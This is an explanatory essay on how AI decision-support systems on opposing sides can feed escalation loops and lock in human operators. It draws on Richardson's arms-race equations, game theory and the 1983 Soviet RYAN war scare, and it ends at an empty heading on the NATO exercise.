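# Action-counteraction feedback loops in AI-supported military decision systems, and how they trap human operators

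## What the loop is and where the human operator stands in it

An action-counteraction loop is an exchange between two opponents in which each side's move prompts the other's next move. Such exchanges are as old as war, but for decades armed forces have been handing parts of the work of preparing each reply to decision-support systems, software that gathers data, assesses a situation or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. When both sides use such software, each reply becomes data for the opponent's system, and the people who approve the replies know the situation mainly through their own system. The fear is that this will lead to inadvertent escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that results from moves not meant to cause it.

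### A border incident

Two invented states, Arda and Belen, face each other across a river, and the regional commander on each bank has a decision-support system.

At 05:10 lightning knocks out a row of Ardan border sensors. The Ardan commander does not know why they went silent and switches on two air-defence radars as a precaution. Belen's software detects the radars at 05:25. In the records its developers used to build it, radars that came on together before dawn often preceded an air attack, so it estimates a 30 percent chance of attack and recommends moving the aircraft out of the nearest base. The Belenese commander agrees, since parked aircraft are easy to destroy and moving them hurts nobody.

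At 05:50 Arda's software counts aircraft leaving Belen's base, labels the movement "preparation for a strike" and recommends bringing artillery forward as a deterrent. By 06:20 the guns are in range of Belen, whose software now puts the chance of attack at 70 percent and lists three options: shell the guns, fire missiles at the radars, or jam the radars. Belen's commander picks jamming, the mildest option. Ten minutes later the Ardan radar screens turn white, and Arda's software classifies the jamming as the opening of an attack and marks its 05:50 assessment "confirmed".

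Both commanders were cautious throughout, and they are now a few minutes from shooting at each other.

The story contains two loops. One is the action-counteraction loop between Arda and Belen, in which radars led to dispersed aircraft, dispersed aircraft to guns, and guns to jamming. The other is between the system and its operator, meaning anyone who acts on its output, from a radar crew to a commander. The system gives the operator a picture of the situation, then options, then a report on what the chosen option achieved. Either loop can run without the other. A staff can work through a faulty target list against people who never respond, and states alarmed each other into war long before they had computers.

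When the two loops are joined, the enemy's reaction enters the operator-system loop as new evidence. Belen did jam the radars, but the Ardan guns provoked the jamming. Software that treats Belen's moves as signs of Belen's intentions, without accounting for Arda's effect on them, will count the jamming as proof of a plan that did not exist at 05:50.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL) divides the risk in much the same way. Automated systems on opposing sides can set each other off in ways people cannot predict, and commanders short of time can defer more and more to their own machines. CERL adds that unless all sides have a way to stop the exchange, a human in the loop (a person who must approve an action before it happens) may only delay escalation.

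"Action-counteraction" describes this pattern. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) uses similar wording as a criticism. It follows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in arguing that nobody can force war into "sequential models of action and counter-reaction". The objection is fair for the timetable above, which is tidier than any real crisis. Several moves may be under way at once, some of them unrelated to the opponent. To identify an action-counteraction loop in a real case, an analyst therefore has to show that a particular move was a response to a particular earlier one.

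### What the software does

Discussions of military decisions usually use terms from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), dates the concept to the 1970s. In the popular version, the side that completes the cycle faster keeps presenting its opponent with problems that the opponent has no time to work through.

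Decision-support systems go back to the same decade, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) places their functions along Boyd's cycle. In the observe stage, software sorts raw intelligence. Image-recognition models pick out tanks and aircraft in sensor feeds, and language software translates and summarises intercepted calls. In the orient stage, software fuses these pieces into one picture of the situation. In the decide stage, it generates, compares and ranks courses of action. People and their weapons carry out the act stage, but the software is soon in use again. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Holland Michel, 2024), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how analysts look for information after an attack on whether it achieved its objective and, if need be, plan another; their assessment feeds the observe stage of the next cycle.

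Older systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. Given an aircraft's fuel and speed, such a system returns the same range every time. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples. They classify an object as a missile if it sufficiently resembles the objects labeled "missile" in the training data. They can handle problems that nobody could write rules for, but users often cannot tell why a system produced a given output.

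An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Decision support, by design, leaves a person the power to accept, revise or reject what the machine proposes. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, treat this as the crucial difference. Regulation also follows the distinction. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's principal directive on lethal autonomy does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The distinction also holds for the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, separate automated self-defence, which could start a conflict through, for example, a clash of underwater drones, from decision support, where people would remain the "final arbiters".

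How much control that final say gives the operator depends on the system. Holland Michel argues in the ICRC report that a sufficiently complex system leaves its user only a yes-or-no judgement about whether to trust it. Sam White (2026) of the US Army War College describes a further step, in which a commander sets a confidence threshold in advance and the system acts by itself whenever a prediction exceeds it. Missile defences such as Aegis and Iron Dome already work like this. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) observe in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the person's role, though in many instances it appears to weaken it.

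Militaries want these systems partly because people cannot do some tasks without them. The few people in an air-defence crew, for example, cannot scan the whole sky by eye. Militaries also want speed. Holland Michel cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut the time needed to develop courses of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes. In its preface to the report, the ICRC also accepts a humanitarian case for the tools, provided people design and use them properly. The law of war obliges commanders to weigh the available information before they attack, and software can give them more of it, as a better system than Belen's might have done by matching the radars to the thunderstorm.

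### The step that interprets

Johnson argues that the risk of AI-supported decision systems lies in the "orient" step of Boyd's cycle, although the systems are usually promoted for faster observation and faster choice. The popular version of the cycle treats orientation as one of four steps, but Boyd put it at the centre. Orientation is the experience, culture and fresh analysis through which a person interprets new information, and in Boyd's words it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". An error in orientation therefore affects both which signals the staff look for next and what they do about the ones they have.

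At this stage, the software can measure radar emissions but has to infer intent. Holland Michel explains that a system can do this only from measurable stand-ins, each of which rests on an assumption. It might mark a vehicle as hostile because the vehicle departs from "normal" driving, comes from a certain area and appears soon after an enemy action nearby. Strictly, a "threat" label means that the object shares features with earlier threats. Belen's software had only that resemblance to use when it assessed Arda's radars.

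Johnson gives several reasons for thinking machines do this badly. War is directed, as Clausewitz put it, at "an animate object that reacts", so the opponent changes in response to what the predictor does. Data are thin where the stakes are highest. There is almost no record of crises between nuclear powers to learn from, so developers would have to train on simulations. Machines also extrapolate from many past cases, whereas a person can reason from a few odd clues to the explanation that fits them best, and can notice that the situation is new.

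This last contrast is dated, because Johnson was writing in 2022 about narrow, single-task systems. It would be rash to say that current models cannot reason towards an explanation. Johnson also concedes that human intuition has its own biases and blind spots, and that Boyd's cycle is a helpful analogy, not a tested theory. The other two reasons still apply to more capable models, because such a model would still lack a record of how this opponent responds to this move, and its user's response would still change the opponent's behaviour.

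White, writing in November 2026, thinks the orienting step is disappearing. In White's account, systems in service already merge observation and orientation into instant recognition, the next stage anticipates the enemy's move, and the last goes directly from prediction to action. Boyd's loop corrected itself through feedback, and White compares its replacement to an arrow. White warns that between nuclear-armed states, a confident but wrong prediction by one side could trigger a pre-emptive act that sets off the other side's automated response within seconds, but offers no actual case of this. The systems White lists as already working this way, chiefly missile defences and drones on their final approach, have narrow tasks and do not interpret a crisis.

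### Operator lock-in

The human operator in the loop is supposed to catch mistakes. Operator lock-in occurs when the operator can no longer test a system's assumption because that system determines the time available, the data or the options offered. Lock-in has four sources.

Time is the most familiar constraint. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity, which the situation imposes, from induced scarcity, which superiors create. A nuclear missile typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact, and no order can lengthen that. Superiors induce scarcity when they expect staff to approve recommendations as fast as a machine produces them, as news reports alleged of Israeli targeting in Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster software relieves inherent scarcity. Even a highly accurate warning system will occasionally report missiles that are not there. Acting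 on a false report could be catastrophic, so someone has to check each warning, and the checking may use up the minutes that the software saved. They give no figures for the time saved or the time spent checking, so their argument shows that the gain could vanish but not how often it would.

Having plenty of time does not help an officer if every feed into the headquarters passes through the same software. Holland Michel warns that depending on a system is especially harmful when it is the user's only way to learn the relevant facts. The ICRC report cites the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In both cases, the target-recognition systems of the air-defence weapons took in no data from civilian air traffic control. The crews probably knew this, but apparently they were still certain that they were firing at a hostile military aircraft.

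Options limit the operator's freedom in a less obvious way. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the system offers a plan that uses only the forces on station, with a munition that has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. Each exercises judgement, but on a question that the list has framed. Belen's commander was in the same position at 06:20. All three options were hostile acts, so the mildest looked like restraint. The list did not include a telephone call to Arda. Johnson quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues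 that whoever or whatever selects the information people receive, without disclosing what it left out, has power over their "cognitive intake".

The last source of lock-in appears only after the action. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, observe that commanders often learn the effects of an operation through the same data systems that informed the decision. Outcomes are then "inferred rather than directly observed". If the model was wrong about what was in a building, it may be wrong in the same way about what the strike destroyed, and the second error will then seem to confirm the first. Commanders come to judge success by the model's coherence, and the decision loop, in the essay's words, "becomes self-referential". The word "confirmed" on the Ardan screen at 06:30 is an example of this.

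Annett and Giordano argue from the structure of such systems and report no incident or measurement. Military staffs also judged their own work favourably long before they used software. Still, when a staff draws on several sources, there is some chance that one of its members saw something different, and that chance shrinks as the sources merge into one display. Annett and Giordano propose continuous validation against conditions outside the system, though they admit that the pressure for speed also makes it tempting to skip this step.

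Lock-in differs from automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Amoroso and colleagues define the bias as deference to a system's recommendations despite warning signals or "retrievable information to the contrary". A biased operator could retrieve the contrary evidence but does not look for it, or finds it and discounts it. A locked-in operator may look hard and find nothing, because no such evidence is available to them. The ICRC, in its own observations on Holland Michel's findings, describes the locked-in operator as "willing, yet simply unable" to engage meaningfully with the output. Experiments with officers have measured how far people follow a machine's advice. Training and warnings may help against bias, but they do little against lock-in, because a vigilant operator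 can still lack the contrary evidence.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's advice when it is right. Holland Michel notes that a single faulty output can cause it. An operator who has seen several false warnings of civilians near a target may ignore a true one. Distrust does not free a commander from lock-in either, because a commander who dismisses the only available picture has no better one to act on.

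### The claim in four steps

Together, the two loops could make a conflict grow against the wishes of both sides, but this claim is largely untested. Holland Michel reports only "speculation" that decision support at the national command level might contribute to runaway escalation, and no publicly known event shows the whole sequence. However, the parts of the sequence can be checked separately against the record.

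1. **Systems misread moves.** Software, or a procedure that works like software, assigns a hostile meaning to an act that had another purpose. The evidence would be a wrong assessment that reached someone with authority to act on it, together with some record of what the other side in fact intended.

2. **Replies feed each other.** Each side's answer becomes the input to the other's next assessment. It is not enough that both sides were active, since the later move must have been a response to the earlier one. Whether such an exchange then grows or fades depends on how strong each reply is compared with the move it answers.

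3. **Speed removes correction.** Information that would have exposed the error existed, or somebody could have obtained it, but the next decision came first. A case counts against this step if people had ample time and made the mistake anyway.

4. **Operators confirm the error.** The person in charge takes the opponent's reaction, or the system's own report of results, as proof that the first assessment was right. Here the telling cases include the failures of the pattern, in which an operator with some independent source of knowledge refused to believe the screen.

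## When an exchange of moves grows and when it dies out

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began to describe the causes of war with equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known pair of equations describes an arms race. They are crude, but they give an exact condition for whether an exchange settles or keeps growing. The same condition applies to exchanges that last minutes.

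### Richardson's equations

Call the arms of two countries x and y. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The speed at which the first country's arms grow is dx/dt, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, divides into three parts. The term ky is the first country's reaction to the second country's arms, and k measures how strong that reaction is. The term ax slows this growth, because the more arms a country has, the more their cost wears it down; Smith calls this "fatigue". The term g stands for grievance, a constant push that does not depend on either side's arms. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for the second country. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, let g and h be positive or negative, so that they could also represent goodwill.

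If the second country stops building, the first continues until fatigue balances reaction and grievance, when ax = ky + g. Each extra unit of y therefore eventually adds k/a units of x, and by the same reasoning each extra unit of x eventually adds l/b units of y. After one full round of the loop, an extra unit of either country's arms leads to (k/a) × (l/b), or kl/ab, further units of its own arms. If ab is greater than kl, that product is below one, so each round adds less than the round before and both countries' arms level off. If ab is smaller than kl, each round adds more, and a small push away from any balance keeps growing.

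Grievances affect the level at which the race settles but cannot make it settle. With a and b at 1, k and l at 0.9, and grievances of 10 on each side, both countries stop at 100 units of arms. If k and l rise to 0.95, both countries stop at 200. If k and l reach 1, the countries never stop arming. A slight increase in sensitivity can therefore greatly raise the level of arms even when the race still settles.

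Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret ab as the two sides' self-restraint and kl as their mutual fear. Opponents who fear each other can therefore have a stable relationship if their restraint is stronger than their fear. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to wars that did not draw in the great powers. The pressure to escalate may have been high in these wars, provided that de-escalation was strong enough to offset it. AI could affect both escalation and de-escalation. AI-generated disinformation could disrupt the communication that ends a crisis, while better early warning could help it.

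Smith points out that three countries may form an unstable group even if every pair of them is stable. If each country answers every other's move at 0.6 of its strength, an exchange between any two dies out quickly. An exchange among all three grows, because each country now answers two opponents and responds with 1.2 units when both move by one unit.

### A turn-by-turn example

In a crisis, the sides move in turns. Suppose Arda and Belen, the two states on the river, each have a response ratio of 0.9. This ratio is the strength of a side's reply relative to the move it believes it is answering, and it corresponds to k/a in Richardson's equations. The numbers in this example are invented and do not estimate the behaviour of any real system.

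Arda makes a move of intensity 100. Belen perceives it correctly and answers with 90, Arda answers with 81, and the exchange fades. Each round trip (one reply from each side) reduces the intensity by 19 percent.

Suppose both decision-support systems now overestimate every move by 15 percent. Belen's software reports Arda's 100 as 115, and Belen's commander answers with 0.9 of that, or 103.5. Arda's software reports this as about 119, and Arda's commander answers with about 107. Both commanders think they are replying with less than they received, but each reply is actually 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 times the move it answers. Each round trip adds about 7.1 percent, so the intensity doubles in about ten round trips, which takes ten days at one round trip a day or ten minutes at one a minute. The same arithmetic applies to automated trading programs that react to one another's sales.

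| Who overestimates | Calculation | Change per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | −19% |
| Both sides, by 15% | 1.035 × 1.035 = 1.071 | +7.1% |
| One side only, by 15% | 0.9 × 1.035 = 0.93 | −7% |

The last row matters for policy because it shows that one side can end the growth by repairing its own system, without the opponent's agreement or knowledge. That repair would not be enough if the other side's error were larger or the response ratio were closer to one.

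The operators can also stop the growth. Suppose operators on both sides notice and remove part of the overestimate before they choose a reply. The exchange dies out if the remaining overestimate is below about 11 percent, since 0.9 × 1.11 is just under one. To get from 15 percent to 11, they have to correct about 26 percent of the error. If only one side's operators make corrections, they have to remove about 51 percent.

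Automation bias lowers the share of the error that operators correct, and lock-in can reduce that share to zero. Operators can also make the exchange worse by escalating. If each commander takes the other's reply as proof of hostile intent and raises the response ratio from 0.9 to 1, while the 15 percent error remains, intensity grows by 32 percent with each round trip and doubles within three round trips.

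The example assumes that the system always errs in the same direction. If it overestimated one move by 15 percent and underestimated the next by the same amount, the two errors would nearly cancel and the exchange would die out. A system whose errors vary in direction is therefore less dangerous here than one that consistently overestimates the threat. Developers might build in that bias on purpose, because missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm.

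### Slowing an exchange and damping it

If Arda and Belen each wait a day before replying, the doubling takes longer but still happens, because the wait doesn't change the ratio of 1.035. Slowing an exchange lengthens the time between moves, whereas damping it makes each reply weaker relative to the real move before it.

In Richardson's equations, delaying the replies does not make a growing exchange die out, even though each side's self-restraint continues to work during the delay. Suppose the delay affects only the reaction terms, so that each country responds to its opponent's arms as they stood some time ago but feels its own fatigue at once. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2014) proves a theorem that covers this case. The delayed system settles if, and only if, the same system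 without the delay would settle. The delay may vary over time, as long as it has an upper limit.

A delay can do harm if it slows restraint as well as replies. Faria and Martynyuk analysed equations in which each side responds late to its own arms as well as to its opponent's. They found that a long enough delay makes the balance unstable even when ab is greater than kl, and that the threshold is only a third of what an earlier mathematician, Hill, had calculated. If a and b are 1 per day and k and l are 0.9, the threshold by their formula is about 20 hours. With a longer delay, the two sides' levels swing back and forth more and more widely. In a crisis, restraint would be late if a headquarters learned of its own units' advance as slowly as it learned of the enemy's, or if orders to stand down took as long as orders to attack. Anyone designing an agreed pause would therefore want it to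 delay replies but not withdrawals.

A pause does damp the exchange when someone uses it to correct the error. An hour would have been enough for Belen's staff to connect the Ardan radars with the thunderstorm, if they had a weather report and thought to check it. Tempers may also cool, in which case the commanders answer with less than 0.9 and the exchange fades faster. But locked-in staff will probably still have the same 15 percent after the hour.

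### When a strong reply makes the opponent stop

So far, a stronger move has always drawn a stronger reply. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how leaders misjudge one another, called this the spiral model, and in *War and Misperception* (1988) he associates it with the First World War. In this model, two states that could have settled their differences each exaggerate the other's hostility. Each relies on threats to prevent war, and the threats convince the other that it was right to be afraid.

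In the deterrence model, which Jervis associates with the Second World War, the danger is an aggressor who underestimates the other side's willingness to fight. Restraint looks like weakness and invites attack, while a firm reply can stop the aggressor. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* explains that conciliation is safer under the spiral model, but threats are safer under the deterrence model. Richardson also made some allowance for deterrence. In his 1951 article, he included a constant for each side's "submissiveness" because he thought governments acquire arms partly to overawe their enemies.

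The Ardan commander who moved the guns forward at 05:50 was acting on the deterrence model. If Belen had been preparing a strike, the guns might have prevented it. Jervis thinks the dispute between the two models is mostly about what a particular adversary wants, rather than how conflict works in general. This is a problem for decision-support software, which is worst at judging intentions.

It also affects the choice of remedy. A government that lowers its response ratio to calm an exchange takes a risk if the opponent is an aggressor. Correcting an overestimate carries much less risk, because the commander still answers the real move as firmly as intended. Underestimates need correcting too, because software that regularly underestimated an aggressor's moves would lead to the weak replies that are dangerous under the deterrence model.

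Jervis judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume that others can see their peaceful intentions, so they mistake a defensive reaction for unprovoked hostility. In 1950, as American troops approached the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that China would not intervene because it understood that the Americans were no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that it had been hostile all along. This is the same kind of error as the word "confirmed" on the Ardan screen, though no computer was involved. As a remedy, Jervis's earlier article, *Deterrence and Perception*, suggests that every government have an office to reconstruct how the adversary sees the world, and that every policy paper include a section on how others would perceive each option.

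Leaders also notice threats, such as crises and new weapons, more readily than concessions. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West. Software that scans for launches and deployments could easily have the same bias, because it generates no alert when an adversary leaves a radar switched off.

Hostility can rise without a spiral. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly strong threats and measures through the 1930s, but Jervis argues that these mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would fight rather than accept it. Better information would not have reconciled those aims. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, adds a case in which neither side misperceives anything. Each knows that its defences threaten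 the other and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. In the numerical example, both sides would perceive every move accurately and respond with one 1.1 times as strong. The exchange would then grow by 21 percent per round trip with no error for an operator to find.

### States that choose their replies

Many scholars reject the idea that states react to each other by formula. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, examined 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces that two US defence secretaries had given to Congress. In 49 of the 51 cases, the Soviet Union deployed more than the middle of the forecast range. This contradicted the arms race theory of the time, which held that American planners habitually overestimated the Soviet programme and then built too much in response. Wohlstetter also denied that a high estimate must produce a strong reaction.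 Defence Secretary Robert McNamara gave the expected growth of Soviet forces as a reason not to build a large missile defence around American cities.

These forecasts were about numbers of weapons, so they do not contradict Jervis on hostile intentions. But they do show that nobody can assume, without measuring, that a real system overestimates by 15 percent.

Smith finds little evidence in military spending data for stable equations of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow such a pattern from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Even when two countries' budgets rise together, each may be responding to its own arms industry or to a third country.

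Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the states in Richardson's model make no decisions. In Fearon's model, two equal states choose in every period whether to build weapons and whether to attack. They look ahead, and their arms race does not grow without limit. They either build up to a level at which a sudden extra effort would no longer make an attack worthwhile, or fight at the outset because reaching that level would cost too much.

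Richardson himself acknowledged that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he called the treatment of large groups as deterministic a caricature. His description fits a commander with two minutes to approve a recommendation better than it fits a cabinet preparing next year's budget. It may fit some software less well, since *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by large language models, AI systems trained on text, in simulated nuclear crises.

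The objection rules out a fixed ratio of 0.9 and the figures that depend on it, such as the doubling time and the 26 percent, because opponents who think ahead will change their ratio as the stakes rise. But even a perfectly strategic commander chooses based on a perceived move, and an error in perception can change the choice.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) studies a simple game in which two players can each act peacefully or aggressively. A normal player prefers mutual peace to any other outcome but would rather fight an aggressor than stay peaceful. As an invented example, suppose mutual peace is worth 1, mutual aggression 0, attacking a peaceful opponent 0.5, and being attacked while peaceful −1. A normal player should then stay peaceful as long as the chance of facing aggression is below one third. If the true chance is 30 percent, peace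 is the better choice, but a rational player who relies on software that overestimates the chance by 15 percent will see 34.5 percent and attack.

When the players meet repeatedly, a single misread move can start a long conflict between two sides that both want peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that such conflicts can remain fairly likely even when misperceptions become very rare. This is partly because a player does not know when the opponent has misread its move. Arda, for example, never learned how Belen had read its radars.

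*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) presents an earlier model that also shows how such a conflict can end. After enough time, the players conclude that it probably began with a mistake, so the fighting reveals little about what the other side is like. One of them then tries a peaceful move. A player can reach that conclusion only by keeping in mind that the first report may have been false, which is hard for an Ardan officer whose screen has marked it "confirmed".

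## The Soviet RYAN warning programme and the war scare of 1983

In 1981 the Soviet Union ordered its intelligence services to look for signs that the West was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. They called the programme RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and linked it to a computer model that scored Soviet strength against American strength. By late 1983, after two years of military probes and alerts, some Soviet commanders may have suspected that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack.

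RYAN did not use AI in the present sense. Officers collected the signs by hand and sent them by cable, and NATO had no automated system responding to them. The episode therefore can't show how fast two automated systems might escalate, but it is better evidence on two slower parts of the problem, namely what happens to doubts inside a warning system built to find one thing and whether leaders believe its output.

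### What the stations had to look for

Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (CIA, 1997) traces the programme to a closed meeting of officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, in May 1981. Yuri Andropov, who then headed the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982, told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service, would work together to watch for it. Commanders who had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941 took the idea seriously.

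The search became urgent in February 1983 because of the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany at the end of the year. KGB headquarters estimated that it could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, notes that the missile had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not have reached Moscow from its planned sites. Sources in the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact put the range at 2,500 kilometres, almost 40 percent too high.

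Since the missiles would give so little warning, the KGB tried to detect the decision to fire them. Headquarters assumed that even a secret decision would require noticeable consultations and preparations, and that the strike would come seven to ten days after a preliminary decision. It told its stations, the KGB offices in Soviet embassies, what to watch.

Simon Miles, a historian who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, describes the resulting list in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Officers were to note when secretaries arrived at the White House, whether car parks were unusually full and whether officials suddenly left dinners and balls. Other signs included museums closing, blood banks being dispersed and livestock being slaughtered in large numbers. According to the Advisory Board, officers in the United States also had to track the movement of gold, fine jewellery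 and rare paintings.

Any of these signs might accompany preparations for war, but they all have ordinary causes too. The final list, which the Warsaw Pact services completed only in 1986, had 292 entries. Suppose each entry had a 1 percent chance of appearing for a harmless reason in any fortnight, independently of the others. An officer who watched them all would see an average of about three per fortnight, and none in only about one fortnight in twenty. Headquarters could not tell whether three signs were a warning unless it knew how many to expect in peacetime.

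### A score for the balance of power

The KGB developed the computer model in the 1970s, before the alert, according to the Advisory Board. It reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not evaluate the strategic balance without such a model. The model held some 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves.

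The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. Its specialists believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but they wanted 70 to leave a margin of safety. Below 40, which they regarded as critical, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Advisory Board also reports, citing a source that remains classified, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40.

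The score could fall without any hostile act. If total American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 45 would have fallen to 40, even if the growth had come entirely from factories and farms. The analysts treated Soviet weakness as a warning because they assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might attack. As the Advisory Board describes it, the model did not test that assumption.

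The Advisory Board suspects that the scores impressed Soviet leaders, because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the model seemed scientific. The Board acknowledges that the model's influence on the Politburo is "not clear", and it found no military plan or Politburo contingency plan tied to the score.

Miles doubts that RYAN was working in 1983. He describes it as a research project inside a KGB institute, where officials were still arguing about which indicators to include. A month before the NATO exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Many officials also distrusted using computers for this work. One senior party official said that American systems often mistook flocks of geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and was equally suspicious of Soviet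 software.

The two accounts may partly describe different tools. A model that compared national strength could have been running while the system meant to process the stations' indicators was unfinished. Fischer also mentions an older KGB program that produced a gloomy estimate of world trends in early 1981.

### How doubtful reports became evidence

The stations sent reports whether or not the software worked. From February 1983, those in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. In London, according to the Advisory Board, none of the political officers assigned to RYAN believed an attack was near. Two of them complained to the station chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

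Headquarters had asked for evidence of blood drives, which a government expecting casualties might organise. The London officers learned of a local campaign for donors and reported it, and in March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That month the officers also sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common airbase, which they had read about in a British newspaper.

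The reports usually gave no specific source and little context, so readers in Moscow could not tell whether the information was secret or came from the press, or whether the officer reporting it was sceptical. Headquarters also sent its own assessments to the London station. When a NATO document called for better communications in a crisis, headquarters told the station that this was another significant sign of preparations for a sudden attack. The Advisory Board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and became more anxious as they received them. Headquarters was close to operator lock-in on this channel because it was checking its fears against reports from people who knew what those fears were.

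Much of the detail comes from one station, where Oleg Gordievsky served as a KGB officer while secretly working for British intelligence. But Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, left a similar account. In his memoirs, quoted in Fischer's CIA study, Wolf called the work a "burdensome waste of time" and said the orders were not open to discussion. He nevertheless built a round-the-clock situation centre with a special link to Moscow.

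Most of the dated examples from London are from the spring of 1984, so they cannot have caused any alarm in November 1983. They do show how the channel worked, and the pressure to report had begun earlier. The cycle weakened later in 1984, when the attack Moscow had expected for more than two years still had not come. In January 1985 a senior official at headquarters replied with "a strong Russian expletive" when his friend, the acting head of the London station, tried to discuss RYAN with him.

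### Probes, alerts and an airliner

Meanwhile, American and Soviet forces were reacting to each other directly. In mid-February 1981, American bombers and fighter-bombers began flying towards Soviet borders at irregular intervals and turning away at the last minute. US officials intended the first flights to deter Moscow from using force against the Solidarity movement in Poland. RYAN followed three months later. Fischer thinks the flights may have prompted it, but can establish only the order of events. Gordievsky attributed RYAN to Soviet paranoia combined with President Ronald Reagan's rhetoric.

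In the late summer of 1981, a fleet of 83 American and allied ships used radio silence and false radar signals to pass undetected between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States also saw itself as responding to Soviet exercises, which had become larger and more menacing in the preceding years. But the fleet's success gave Soviet commanders a new reason to distrust their own sensors. RYAN was partly an attempt to use spies to make up for the gaps in what those sensors could detect.

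In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. Four days later, Andropov accused the United States of preparing a first strike. A shield would look defensive to its owner, but it would also stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike.

The best-documented chain of moves and replies began in the Pacific that April. During a large fleet exercise, US Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. Moscow protested that American planes had flown 32 kilometres into Soviet airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes. Soviet air defences remained on alert through the spring and summer, and the authorities transferred, reprimanded or dismissed some senior officers. On 1 September, air defence units in the region tracked Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747, for more than an hour as it crossed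 Soviet territory, then shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard.

Fischer concludes in his CIA study that the local commander made a serious but honest mistake, taking the airliner for an American reconnaissance plane while his forces were still anxious about the April intrusion. According to a Soviet journalist, however, a new law introduced after that intrusion had authorised local commanders to destroy any intruding aircraft. If so, panic played a smaller part, though the law would still have been a response to the American flight.

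Each government then treated the other's behaviour as proof of what it already believed, a pattern that fits the spiral model. Reagan called the shooting "an act of barbarism". By the next day the CIA and the National Security Agency had concluded that the Soviets probably did not know the plane was civilian. That finding could have softened the American response, but the official accusation never changed. In Moscow, the Defence Ministry and the KGB told the Politburo in a secret memorandum that American intelligence had organised the flight, partly to provide an excuse for a worldwide anti-Soviet campaign, and such a campaign had indeed followed. Andropov declared on 29 September that recent events had "completely" dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve.

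The Politburo did correct one part of the exchange. Miles reports that on 24 November it decided Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace as the Korean airliner had.

### The NATO exercise

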